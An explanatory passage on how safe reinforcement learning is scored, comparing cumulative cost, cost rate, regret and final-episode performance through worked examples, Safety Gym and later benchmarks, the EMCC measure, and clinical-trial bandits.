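# Counting the cost of learning: cumulative cost over an agent's lifetime and final-episode performance as measures of safe adaptation

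## What is measured: episodes, costs, regret and a lifetime

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, such as a simulator, a warehouse or a kitchen with people in it, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when it does well. The agent isn't told the right action, so it tries different ones and learns to favour those that lead to higher rewards. Some of the actions it tries will do damage, because it cannot predict which ones are harmful.

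Researchers call the problem of limiting this damage safe exploration. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) noted that most of the field's successes had come from simulators, where an agent can crash without consequence. They expected training to move into the real world as tasks became too complex to simulate. An agent that learns among people might injure someone in its first hour and work faultlessly by its hundredth. A test in the hundredth hour would miss the injury, but a total counted from the first hour would include it. The difference between the two measures depends on how their terms are defined, and researchers use several of the key terms in more than one sense.

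### Agents, episodes and budgets

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a laboratory rat learning a maze with cheese at the end. An episode is one bounded attempt at the task, here a trip from the start to the cheese. After each episode, the experimenter puts the rat back at the start, which is called a reset. The rat's policy is the rule it uses to choose its turns. A program's policy is a function, often a neural network, from what the agent observes to what it does next, and learning means changing that function. The return is the sum of rewards in one episode. A learning curve plots the return over successive episodes, rising while the agent improves and flattening when little is left to learn. The learning phase is the period in which experience still changes the agent's behaviour. Adaptation is learning that resumes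 later, when a trained agent meets a new task or a new building.

Reward alone is a poor record of harm. A designer who subtracts a penalty for each collision has to guess how large it should be, and Ray and colleagues point out that a small penalty leaves the agent unsafe while a severe one may stop it from learning anything. They therefore record cost separately from reward. In their simulated robot tasks, the environment issues a cost of 1 at each step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard, and 0 at every other step. The episode cost is the sum of these values, so it counts the unsafe steps in an episode. The designer also sets a budget, which is the highest acceptable episode cost.

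These parts together make a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the standard model of the problem. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.) With $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ for the number of steps in an episode and $d$ for the budget, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

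The goal is to get the highest average return while keeping the average episode cost within the budget. Some papers also apply a discount factor, which gives later steps less weight, but the sums here leave it out.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even if some episodes exceed the budget. A policy that costs 4 in every episode and a policy that costs 40 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest have the same expected cost, and a budget of 5 admits both. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their constraint does not guarantee a cost below $d$ on every run. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take an isolated unsafe step.

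The formula has a second gap, which bears more directly on learning. It constrains a single policy, but a learning agent goes through many. The agent may use a very bad policy in the first episode, a poor one in the fiftieth and an excellent one in the thousandth, and training still counts as a success if the last one solves the CMDP. Vignola and colleagues close this gap by requiring the expected cost of $\pi_k$, the policy in episode $k$, to stay within $d$ for every $k$ from the start. Nobody can certify a first policy as safe without some prior knowledge of how the environment behaves, so their method assumes a rough model of the environment and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the environment the model allows. Most agents start with less, so some cost during learning is to be expected.

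### Scoring a whole run

In a run of $K$ episodes, $C_k$ is the cost of episode $k$. The simplest score is the final-episode cost, $C_K$. In practice, researchers average over the last few episodes or test the finished policy separately, and they report return as well as cost. The pair is the final-episode performance. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in the field, where the algorithms considered best have high expected reward and low expected cost at the end of training.

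The cumulative cost adds up everything:

$$\text{cumulative cost} = C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_K .$$

The cost rate is the cumulative cost divided by the number of steps the agent took over the same period. Both measures cover the agent's lifetime, which means all the interaction being judged, including the learning phase.

Papers use "cumulative cost" in different senses. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) uses it as above, for the total from all interaction up to a given point in training. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses it for the running total within a single episode, for a policy that has stopped learning. The "cumulative" constraint of a CMDP also applies to a sum over one episode. A paper can therefore report that an agent kept its cumulative cost under 25 even though the agent took many thousands of unsafe steps during training.

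Regret is also a sum over the lifetime, but it measures the agent against a benchmark, usually the best policy that meets the constraint. For reward, it is the return the benchmark would have earned minus the return the agent did earn, added up over the episodes. For cost the sign turns round. If the benchmark policy has expected episode cost $C^*$, then

$$\text{cost regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - C^*) = \text{cumulative cost} - K\,C^* .$$

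So cumulative cost equals cost regret only when $C^* = 0$, that is, when the benchmark policy never does anything unsafe. It often does, because reward and cost conflict in most of these tasks. The short way to the goal runs past the hazards, so the best policy within a budget of 25 may well incur some cost. Ray and colleagues call their cost rate a measure of regret but subtract no benchmark. This amounts to comparing the agent with one that never incurs a cost, whether or not such an agent could do the task.

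Subtracting the benchmark's cost does not change the ranking of two agents with equally long lifetimes, because both totals fall by the same $K\,C^*$. It can reverse the ranking when the lifetimes differ. Suppose one agent incurs a cost of 40 over 10 episodes and another incurs 60 over 20. The first has the lower cumulative cost, but if the benchmark incurs 3 per episode, the first has a regret of 10 and the second a regret of 0.

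A few other measures recur alongside these sums. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. An episode's excess cost is the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it does not, so a safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one, whereas it can in a plain sum of differences between cost and budget. The peak is the worst single value over the lifetime. Simple regret, despite its name, belongs with the final scores because it is the shortfall of the one option recommended at the end.

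### Two agents over ten episodes

Suppose two agents learn the same task for ten episodes of 100 steps each and earn equal returns throughout. Agent A's episode costs fall as it learns, from 30 to 20, 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, while Agent B's cost is 4 in every episode. Because their returns are equal, the agents have the same reward regret whatever the benchmark, but the cost measures distinguish them.

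| Measure over the ten episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Final-episode cost | 0 | 4 |
| Cumulative cost | 70 | 40 |
| Cost rate (per step) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Cost regret, benchmark cost 3 | 40 | 10 |
| Peak episode cost | 30 | 4 |
| Violation rate, budget 5 | 30% | 0% |
| Total excess cost, budget 5 | 45 | 0 |

A does better in the final episode, and B does better on every other row. But the lifetime measures can also disagree with one another. If the budget is lowered from 5 to 3, B exceeds it by 1 in each of the ten episodes, while A exceeds it in only four but by much more. A then has the lower violation rate, 40% against 100%, but B still has the lower total excess cost, 10 against 53. A regulator who counts breaches would therefore choose A, while an insurer who pays by the unit of damage would choose B.

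A summed cost also doesn't record how the unsafe steps were spread over time. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) draw two paths along the edge of a forbidden zone with similar total costs. The agent's longest unbroken stretch inside the zone is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that the long stretch is more harmful and that the agent learns less from it about where the boundary lies, and they propose a measure based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. This measure suits harms that build up, such as overheating, but is less suited to a robot that strikes people, since eight separate blows are hardly better than eight in a row.

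Even if neither agent changes its behaviour after episode 10, the order of their cumulative costs reverses. A continues at a cost of 0 per episode and B at 4, so A's total, which is 30 higher after ten episodes, loses 4 of that gap with each further episode. After episode 17 the totals are 70 for A and 68 for B, and after episode 18 they are 70 and 72. From then on A has the lower total, by a margin that grows every episode. At episode 100 the totals are 70 and 400.

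A lifetime measure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many episodes it covers. B has the lower cumulative cost after ten episodes, but A has the lower cumulative cost after twenty. The point at which A overtakes B also depends on what is assumed about episodes not yet observed. If A settled at a cost of 1 instead of 0, the totals would be equal after episode 20, and A's would be lower only from episode 21.

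Cumulative cost depends as much on when the count starts as on when it ends. If A spends its first three episodes in a simulator before working among people, the lifetime that concerns those people runs from episode 4 to episode 10. Over those seven episodes, A's cumulative cost is 10 and B's is 28. Anyone who reports a cumulative cost has to say when the count began and in what environment.

Patterson and colleagues give the same warning about returns. They write that a short experiment evaluates early learning, a longer one evaluates whether the agent gets near the best performance, and a very long one evaluates whether it stays there. In their maze example, the agent's return was close to zero for a stretch early on and later hovered between 0.84 and 0.86, about the best possible. The average over the whole curve was still 0.827, because the bad start took up a small part of the run. A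 long run dilutes a cost rate in the same way. Over 1,000 episodes, A's rate falls from 0.07 to 0.0007, although its total remains 70 unsafe steps.

The length of a lifetime also needs a stated unit, either episodes or steps. The choice makes no difference for A and B, whose episodes all last 100 steps, but it can matter a good deal when episode lengths vary. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that stumbles on the goal in 100. In episode 2 the first agent looks far better, but it has had a hundred times the experience. They therefore recommend a fixed number of steps. The length can also depend on when an agent reaches a target. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* plots the highest reward an agent has reached so far against its cumulative cost, which shows how much cost each method needed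 to reach a given level. However, a single lucky episode counts as reaching that level, and the curve leaves out any cost the agent incurs afterwards.

### Learning, the test curve and the finished policy

Papers on safe learning often plot cost against training time. The area under the curve is sometimes the harm done in training, as readers will naturally assume, but often the curve shows something else.

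An agent incurs costs during learning in the same steps that supply its training data. Ray and colleagues want safety during exploration to be measured over all of this experience, which they explicitly contrast with experience from separate test runs.

The line may instead be a test curve. At intervals during training, the researcher runs the current policy in several test episodes that do not feed back into the learning, and plots the average. This can differ from performance during training because a learning agent does not always act on its best guess. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, define a learning algorithm as one that outputs, at each moment, both an action and its current best guess at a good policy, and the action need not come from that policy. Agents often follow their best guess most of the time and occasionally act at random to explore.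 Suppose an agent acts at random on one step in twenty, one in ten of those random steps is unsafe, and its best guess is now perfectly safe. The test curve is then at zero, while the agent incurs an expected cost of 0.5 in each 100-step training episode, or 500 over a thousand episodes. Adding up the shortfalls along a test curve therefore gives a quantity that has the form of a regret but includes nothing the agent did while learning.

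Test curves are still useful because the budget in a CMDP applies to expected cost, and a single training episode gives only a noisy estimate of that. Vignola and colleagues estimate expected cost at each training episode from several separate test runs. If the agent acts during training by the same policy that is tested, the resulting curve is a fair guide to the average cost of learning, though it does not record the costs actually incurred.

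The final policy's score does not include the costs incurred during training. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) train each agent for 500 million steps and take their main results from 128 test episodes of the final policy, which they call safe if its average episode cost is below 25. They also examined the training curves and found that methods with nearly the same final score had different costs during training. They measure this as the average excess cost over training, divided by the budget. By the same formula, agent A, with a budget of 5, would score 0.9. In one task, a humanoid robot must move forward under a speed limit. All the methods they tracked through training met the budget at the end, but all except one had exceeded it earlier. The average excess for one method, P3O, was larger than the budget itself. The measure uses the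 policy's evaluated cost at each stage of training, so it is an area under a curve, not a count of unsafe steps.

The exception was a method named FOCOPS, but Tomilin and colleagues also report that it barely learned that task. P3O, which overshot most on seven of the eight tasks, was on average the quickest to reach high reward. An agent that never attempts anything can have a cumulative cost of zero, so the cost of learning has to be reported alongside what the agent learned. The comparison of A and B assumed equal returns, which real agents seldom have.

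All of these robots were simulated, so their falls and collisions hurt nobody. If a developer trains in a simulator and releases only the finished policy, the 128 test episodes may be the right measure, and the overshoot in training may matter little. But when the same method runs on a machine that learns among people, the overshoot predicts injuries. When should harm done during learning count, and in what form?

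## A benchmark that scored safety during training: Safety Gym, 2019

In November 2019 OpenAI published Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe exploration. Its creators, Ray and colleagues, argued that any comparison of methods should count the harm done during learning, but researchers had no agreed way to count it. Some compared the cost curves of several methods and favoured those with fewer or smaller spikes. Others added up how often the agent had entered a forbidden state over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues endorsed the second approach and made a version of it one of the benchmark's three official scores.

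OpenAI's launch post, *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the motive with the example of a robot arm that learns to assemble widgets in a factory. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and hit someone working nearby. A barrier would protect people, as would a switch that shuts the arm down when anyone comes close. But the researchers expected that such simple measures would not always be possible for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions. Those systems would need learning algorithms that are safe while they learn.

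### The robots and what they can hit

Each Safety Gym environment combines a robot, a task and a level of difficulty. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat floor with one control for turning and another for going forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press buttons in sequence or push a box to one place after another. Depending on the environment, it must avoid danger zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 1 has some of these and level 2 has many more.

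Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels to make 18 environments. Nine more environments have nothing to avoid, so researchers can use them to check whether an agent can do the task at all. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe route.

Every unsafe step has a cost of 1, whether the agent drives through a danger zone, hits a gremlin, or touches one vase or two at once. The sum of costs therefore does not measure how bad each unsafe step was.

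Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5%. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. A Point robot that used its full budget in every episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training, and a Doggo robot would take 2.5 million.

### Three scores and a ranking rule

For each training run, Ray and colleagues report the final policy's average return and average episode cost, and the cost rate over all of training. They propose ranking any agent whose final policy exceeds the cost budget below every agent whose final policy meets it. Between two agents that meet the budget after equal amounts of training, one dominates the other if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither dominates.

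Under this rule, an agent whose final policy is even slightly over budget ranks below one whose final policy is within budget, however careful it was during training. Agents A and B from the previous section had equal returns, final episode costs of 0 and 4, and cost rates of 0.07 and 0.04. With a budget of 5, both pass, and B dominates because its cost rate is lower. With a budget of 3, B fails and ranks below A, even though B took 40 unsafe steps and A took 70.

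### The case for cost rate

Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defend it against two alternatives, the total cost and the sum of costs above the budget.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues for the cost rate mainly on the grounds that every unsafe step in training raises it, so a lower rate means fewer unsafe steps.

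The total cost tracks what happened too, but it grows with the length of the run. If one laboratory trains a robot for 5 million steps and another trains an equally dangerous robot for 10 million, the second total will be twice the first. Dividing by the number of steps removes the difference. It also makes the score easy to compare with the budget. If $\rho$ is the cost rate, $T$ the length of an episode and $d$ the budget, then the average training episode met the budget when

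$$\rho\, T \le d .$$

For Safety Gym this means a cost rate of at most 25/1,000, or 0.025.

Ray and colleagues also count costs below the budget, arguing that equal sums of costs typically carry equal risk. If the budget is 5, agent B never exceeds it, so a score based only on excess cost would be a perfect zero, even though B took 40 unsafe steps.

This argument fits poorly with their reason for having a budget, which is that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. If that is true, costs below the budget should not count against an agent during training either. If instead every unsafe step carries the same risk, a final policy that costs 24 per episode is much worse than one that costs 4, and the ranking rule should not treat both as equally safe. Which view is right depends on the harm. A motor can run warm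 indefinitely below some temperature, but no number of collisions with people is harmless. Most of the costs in Safety Gym stand for collisions or trespasses, so counting all of them seems right and the budget of 25 is hard to defend.

Ray and colleagues concede two faults in the cost rate. One is that a much longer run can "average away" harm done early in training. For agents A and B, eight extra episodes are enough. After ten episodes of 100 steps, A's rate is 0.070 and B's is 0.040. If B stops there and A continues to episode 18 without adding any cost, A's rate falls to 70/1,800, or about 0.039. A then looks like the safer learner, although it took 70 unsafe steps and B took 40. If B had also continued to episode 18 at the same rate, its total would have reached 72, and A would deserve the better score. The comparison is therefore misleading only when the runs differ in length, which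 is the case that dividing by steps was meant to handle.

The ranking rule avoids this by comparing only agents with equal amounts of training. But the cost rate and the total cost always rank runs of equal length in the same order, so the rule doesn't use the rate's supposed advantage.

Ray and colleagues also concede that the rate does not reflect instability. An agent whose episode costs alternate between 0 and 8 has the same rate as B, which has a cost of 4 in every episode. With a budget of 5, the alternating agent exceeds the limit in every second episode, and whether its final policy passes depends on when training stops. Peak cost would distinguish the two agents, since it is 8 for the alternating agent and 4 for B. Ray and colleagues regard the unstable run as clearly less desirable but consider the rate a good measure on balance.

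### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five learning methods. PPO and TRPO, general-purpose methods that improve a policy in small, controlled steps, received no information about costs. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for cost and adjust its size during training. OpenAI compares the penalty to a fine for a self-driving car that earns money for each trip. If the car has too many collisions, the fine rises until reckless driving is no longer profitable. The fifth method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update to try to keep within the cost limit throughout training.

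Raw scores differ widely between environments, so Ray and colleagues expressed each one relative to PPO's score in the same environment. They divided return by PPO's return and cost rate by PPO's cost rate. For the final policy's violation they compared the amounts above the budget:

$$\text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)} ,$$

where $J_c$ is the final policy's average episode cost and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If PPO ended with a cost of 75 per episode and another method with 30, the other method's violation would be 5/50, or 0.1. The averages over all 18 environments, with three random seeds (independent repetitions of the training) in each, were as follows.

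| Method | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly met the cost limit at the end of training and had about a quarter of PPO's cost rate, but they earned only a quarter to a third of its return. CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because an earlier paper led by Achiam had found CPO to be the better method.

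Final violation and cost rate mostly rank the methods in the same order, except for the two Lagrangian methods. TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher final return than PPO-Lagrangian (0.331 against 0.24) and a lower final violation (0.018 against 0.026), but a worse cost rate (0.265 against 0.245). Someone who had to work near the robot while it learned would therefore have a reason to choose PPO-Lagrangian, even though TRPO-Lagrangian produces the better finished policy.

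It would be a weak reason, though. The gap in cost rate is about 8%, and Ray and colleagues also report separate averages for each robot, which show where the gap comes from.

| Robot | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, TRPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 0.278 | 0.274 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.238 | 0.244 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.218 | 0.277 |

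On Point the order is reversed, and on Car the two are nearly level. PPO-Lagrangian's training was safer on average almost entirely because of Doggo, the walking robot, which never learned its task under PPO-Lagrangian and had a return of zero.

The small number of seeds is another reason for caution. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues trained several methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and checked how precise the final scores would have been with fewer seeds. The margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three seeds and 22% with five. Those tasks differ from Safety Gym's, and an average over Safety Gym's 18 environments will be steadier than a score on one. Still, a gap of 8% is best read as an illustration that the final scores and the training score can conflict, not as evidence that PPO-Lagrangian is the safer learner.

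The table also can't show whether the average training episode stayed within the limit of 25 unsafe steps, because that depends on how many unsafe steps PPO took. Where PPO averaged 100 per episode over training, a relative cost rate of 0.245 means 24.5 unsafe steps, just under the limit, but where PPO averaged 200, the same rate means 49.

These results are out of date as a guide to which method to use. Ray and colleagues set the methods' tuning parameters by hand and warned that better settings might exist. Tomilin and colleagues later changed one setting that limits the size of PPO's updates, which raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two related methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. P3O and FOCOPS, which did not exist in 2019, were the strongest methods overall in their comparison.

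In 2019, Ray and colleagues pointed out that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep having accidents to keep learning about them. Their cost rate therefore can't fall below a certain level, and the paper recommends research on methods that store and reuse experience. Eckel and colleagues later ran three such methods alongside TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on three tasks from a successor to Safety Gym. All three methods had higher cost rates than either of the older ones on every task. Results were mixed on Eckel's own smaller tasks. Memory evidently isn't enough by itself to produce a low cost rate, though it may make one possible.

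### Does an unsafe step in a simulator count?

Unsafe steps in a simulator hurt nobody, and a developer who releases only the finished policy may need only the final scores. Ray and colleagues largely accept this, but they expect training to move into the real world. They argue that for many problems a simulator will be unavailable or too inaccurate, especially when an AI system has to deal with people or with very complex systems. Methods for transferring a policy from simulation to reality may help, but they do not expect these to be enough. On this view, the cost rate in Safety Gym estimates how much harm a learning method would do if it had to learn on a real machine.

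Gronauer (2022) makes the opposite assumption in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks. He argues that failure in a simulator is acceptable and even desirable, because the agent learns from bad outcomes. For him, the policy only has to be safe once it moves to the physical robot, so he deliberately ignores all violations before the end of training. Yet he reports that none of his five methods got through training without violations, and he concludes that methods of this kind may be unsuitable for learning on real robots. He and Ray and colleagues agree that harm to real people during learning would count, but they disagree about how much learning will take place where real people can be hurt.

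Developments since 2019 favour Gronauer's assumption for walking and wheeled robots. Simulation has become much faster. Tomilin and colleagues report peak speeds 25 to 180 times those of the most widely used earlier benchmark, and they note that some policies trained in fast simulators now work on physical robots. But faster simulation doesn't make simulated people more realistic, and Ray and colleagues were most concerned about human interaction.

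The rehearsal argument has a different weakness. Safety Gym starts counting cost from the robot's first random movements, and few people would let a real robot start learning from there. Gronauer remarks that learning from scratch on a real robot is usually ruled out because data are too expensive. A real robot is more likely to start with a policy that already works in simulation, and the harm that matters is the harm it does after that. Ray and colleagues suggest experiments closer to this situation, in which an agent trains in one environment and then moves to another where either the task or the safety requirement has changed. Measuring the cost after the move would be a better rehearsal than measuring the cost of learning from scratch.

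A cost rate for a single training run also leaves out the runs that came before it. Gronauer tried up to nine combinations of settings with four seeds each, or up to 36 runs for one method on one task. He had to repeat this for every task because no combination worked well on all of them. On physical robots, the discarded runs would also have done damage, and neither the final scores nor the cost rate of the published run would include it.

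### What later benchmarks kept

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the closest successor to Safety Gym, mainly scores the finished policy. It reuses Safety Gym's robots and tasks, adds new ones, and compares 16 methods. It also repeats, in nearly the same words, the prediction that training will shift into the real world. But its main tables omit the cost rate and give each trained policy's return relative to PPO's and its episode cost relative to the budget.

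One of Ji and colleagues' charts covers training, sorting episode costs into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training at both extremes than CPO, whose costs stayed closer to the limit. The chart records instability that a cost rate does not show, but Ji and colleagues did not turn it into a score for ranking methods.

*GUARD*, a 2023 benchmark, kept the training measure. Its summary of results shows reward, cost and cost rate, all relative to TRPO. Of the four benchmarks that Eckel and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only Safety Gym and *GUARD* reported a cost rate. Two years later, Tomilin and colleagues took their main results from the final policy and put their measure of excess cost during training in an appendix.

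The choice of score affects which improvements researchers notice. Gronauer got CPO to meet its budget, where Ray and colleagues had failed, by gradually reducing the random variation in the agent's actions during training and removing it for the final test. This improved the finished policy, but the agent still acts with nearly full randomness in the early episodes, when much of the danger occurs. A benchmark that scores only the final policy gives researchers no reason to look for a method that is safer at the start.

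### Counting unbroken stretches: EMCC

Eckel and colleagues want to measure safety during training but think the cost rate measures it badly, because they regard one long stretch in a forbidden zone as worse than several short ones. They propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) instead.

To calculate it, the researcher first picks a part of training, such as the first third. Within each episode of that part, the researcher finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divides it by the episode's length. A longest run of 8 steps in an episode of 100 gives 0.08. The agent collects episodes in batches, called rollouts, between updates of its policy. For each batch $D$, only the largest value counts:

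$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau} ,$$

where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unsafe run in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. The researcher then keeps a chosen share of the batches with the highest values, one tenth in the published tables, and averages them. The result is the EMCC for that part of training. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a high value means that in its worst moments the agent stayed in danger for most of an episode.

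EMCC can distinguish methods that have the same cost rate. On a small navigation task, CPO and a method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50. WCSAC took no more unsafe steps overall, but its worst stretches of unsafe steps were much longer.

The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions. Eckel and colleagues obtained these results, averaged over three seeds, on a task in which a Point robot earns reward by circling near a boundary.

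| Measure | TRPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| EMCC, first third | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Final episode cost, budget 25 | 74.73 | 182.4 | 92.67 |

SAC-Lagrangian, which reuses stored experience, has nearly twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian but a lower EMCC throughout. Eckel and colleagues take this as a sign that it explored more safely than its cost rate suggests.

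The comparison is slightly unfair because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on this task, while SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The largest of 20 values will usually be higher than a single value, even if the two agents behave identically. WCSAC is a better comparison for SAC-Lagrangian because both collect one episode at a time. SAC-Lagrangian again has the much higher cost rate and the lower EMCC, so the reversal doesn't depend on batch size.

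EMCC's ranking of SAC-Lagrangian as the safer learner is harder to accept, because its finished policy took about 182 unsafe steps per episode, more than seven times the budget. The policy apparently entered the forbidden area repeatedly and left quickly each time. Short visits may be tolerable when harm builds up over time, as in overheating, but if the agent hits a bystander at each unsafe step, the cost rate ranks the learners correctly and EMCC does not.

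EMCC can also favour an agent that no longer avoids unsafe states. In three of the small navigation tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cross the forbidden zone by the shortest path. It ended with about 9 unsafe steps per episode against a budget of 5, yet it had the lowest EMCC of any method in the later stages of training because each crossing was short. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise reading EMCC together with the curve of episode costs.

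### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report different measures, partly because their agents learn in different ways. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) concerns offline learning, in which an agent learns from stored records and takes no actions of its own. It scores the resulting policy by its return and by its cost relative to a threshold. A cost rate would not measure anything here, since any harm happened earlier, when somebody collected the records.

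*SB-TRPO* (2025) reports rewards and costs averaged over the last 50 episodes of training on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The agent incurred these costs while learning, but the average leaves out all earlier episodes. The paper sets the cost budget at zero, with the goal that the agent takes no unsafe steps at all, but an agent could meet that goal in its last 50 episodes after taking unsafe steps in thousands of earlier ones.

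*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) gives the training period more weight. Its agents face a sequence of changing tasks, some with damaged robots, and may return to an earlier task. The paper measures performance by the average return in the last 20 episodes of each task, but safety by the total cost during training, averaged over the agent's visits to the task. Because every change of task starts another period of learning, the agent has no finished policy to test. A safety score taken at the end of each task would leave out the costs that followed the change.

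## A clinical trial: patients treated during learning and patients treated after it

In a clinical trial of two treatments, harm during learning occurs when a patient who might have recovered on the other treatment does not recover. This clearly counts as harm, although researchers can disagree about whether a simulated robot's collisions do. In clinical trials, people disagree about how much harm to accept for the sake of patients who fall ill after the trial.

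Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, trace the statistical study of this choice to work by Thompson in 1933 and Robbins in 1952. The problem is usually called the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines, called arms, with unknown chances of paying out, and has to decide which lever to pull next. In a trial, the arms are treatments, each pull treats one patient, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A bandit is simpler than the robot tasks because one patient's result doesn't change the next patient's chances. It also needs no separate cost signal, because the harm is a failed treatment, which the reward already records.

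Even a crude rule can use results as they come in. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) describes the win–stay, lose–shift rule proposed by Robbins, which repeats a treatment after a success and switches after a failure. If the two treatments succeed in 50% and 30% of patients, the better one is given to an average of 2 patients in a row and the worse one to about 1.4. In the long run, about 58% of patients get the better treatment, compared with 50% if treatments are assigned by coin flip.

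### Cumulative regret and simple regret

Let $\mu^*$ be the success rate of the best treatment, $I_t$ the treatment that patient $t$ receives, and $J_n$ the treatment that the researchers recommend after $n$ patients. The cumulative regret, a lifetime measure, and the simple regret, a final score, are

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}), \qquad r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n} .$$

If the two treatments have success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, each patient given the worse one adds 0.2 to the cumulative regret. A trial that splits 100 patients equally between them therefore has a cumulative regret of 10. Its simple regret is 0 if the researchers recommend the better treatment and 0.2 if they recommend the worse one.

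Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two kinds of product test to explain when each measure is appropriate. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are ill and a wrong treatment does them serious harm, so cumulative regret matters. A company testing several formulas for a skin cream cares only about the one it will sell, so it should minimise simple regret.

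A low cumulative regret does guarantee something about the final choice. Suppose the researchers pick one of the $n$ past patients at random and recommend whatever that patient received. The expected shortfall of the recommendation is then the average shortfall over the trial:

$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,R_n}{n} .$$

If 20 of 100 patients received the worse treatment, the cumulative regret is 4 and this recommendation has an expected simple regret of 0.04. A method that does little harm per patient can therefore always produce a fairly good recommendation. But comparing the treatments' results usually gives a better one, and a low cumulative regret makes that comparison harder.

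### Why doing little harm limits the final choice

Bubeck and colleagues' main theorem concerns any method of assigning treatments and then recommending one. Suppose the method has a guaranteed ceiling on its cumulative regret. This means that there is a function $\varepsilon(n)$ such that, whatever the success rates, $\mathbb{E}R_n \le C\,\varepsilon(n)$ for some constant $C$, which may depend on those rates. Now take any set of three or more treatments whose success rates all differ and are all below 1. For these treatments there is a constant $D \ge 0$ and an order in which to number them such that

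$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)} ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best success rate and the second best. The lower the ceiling on cumulative regret, the higher the floor under simple regret. The condition about numbering rules out luck, since a method that always recommends treatment 1 makes no error when treatment 1 happens to be the best.

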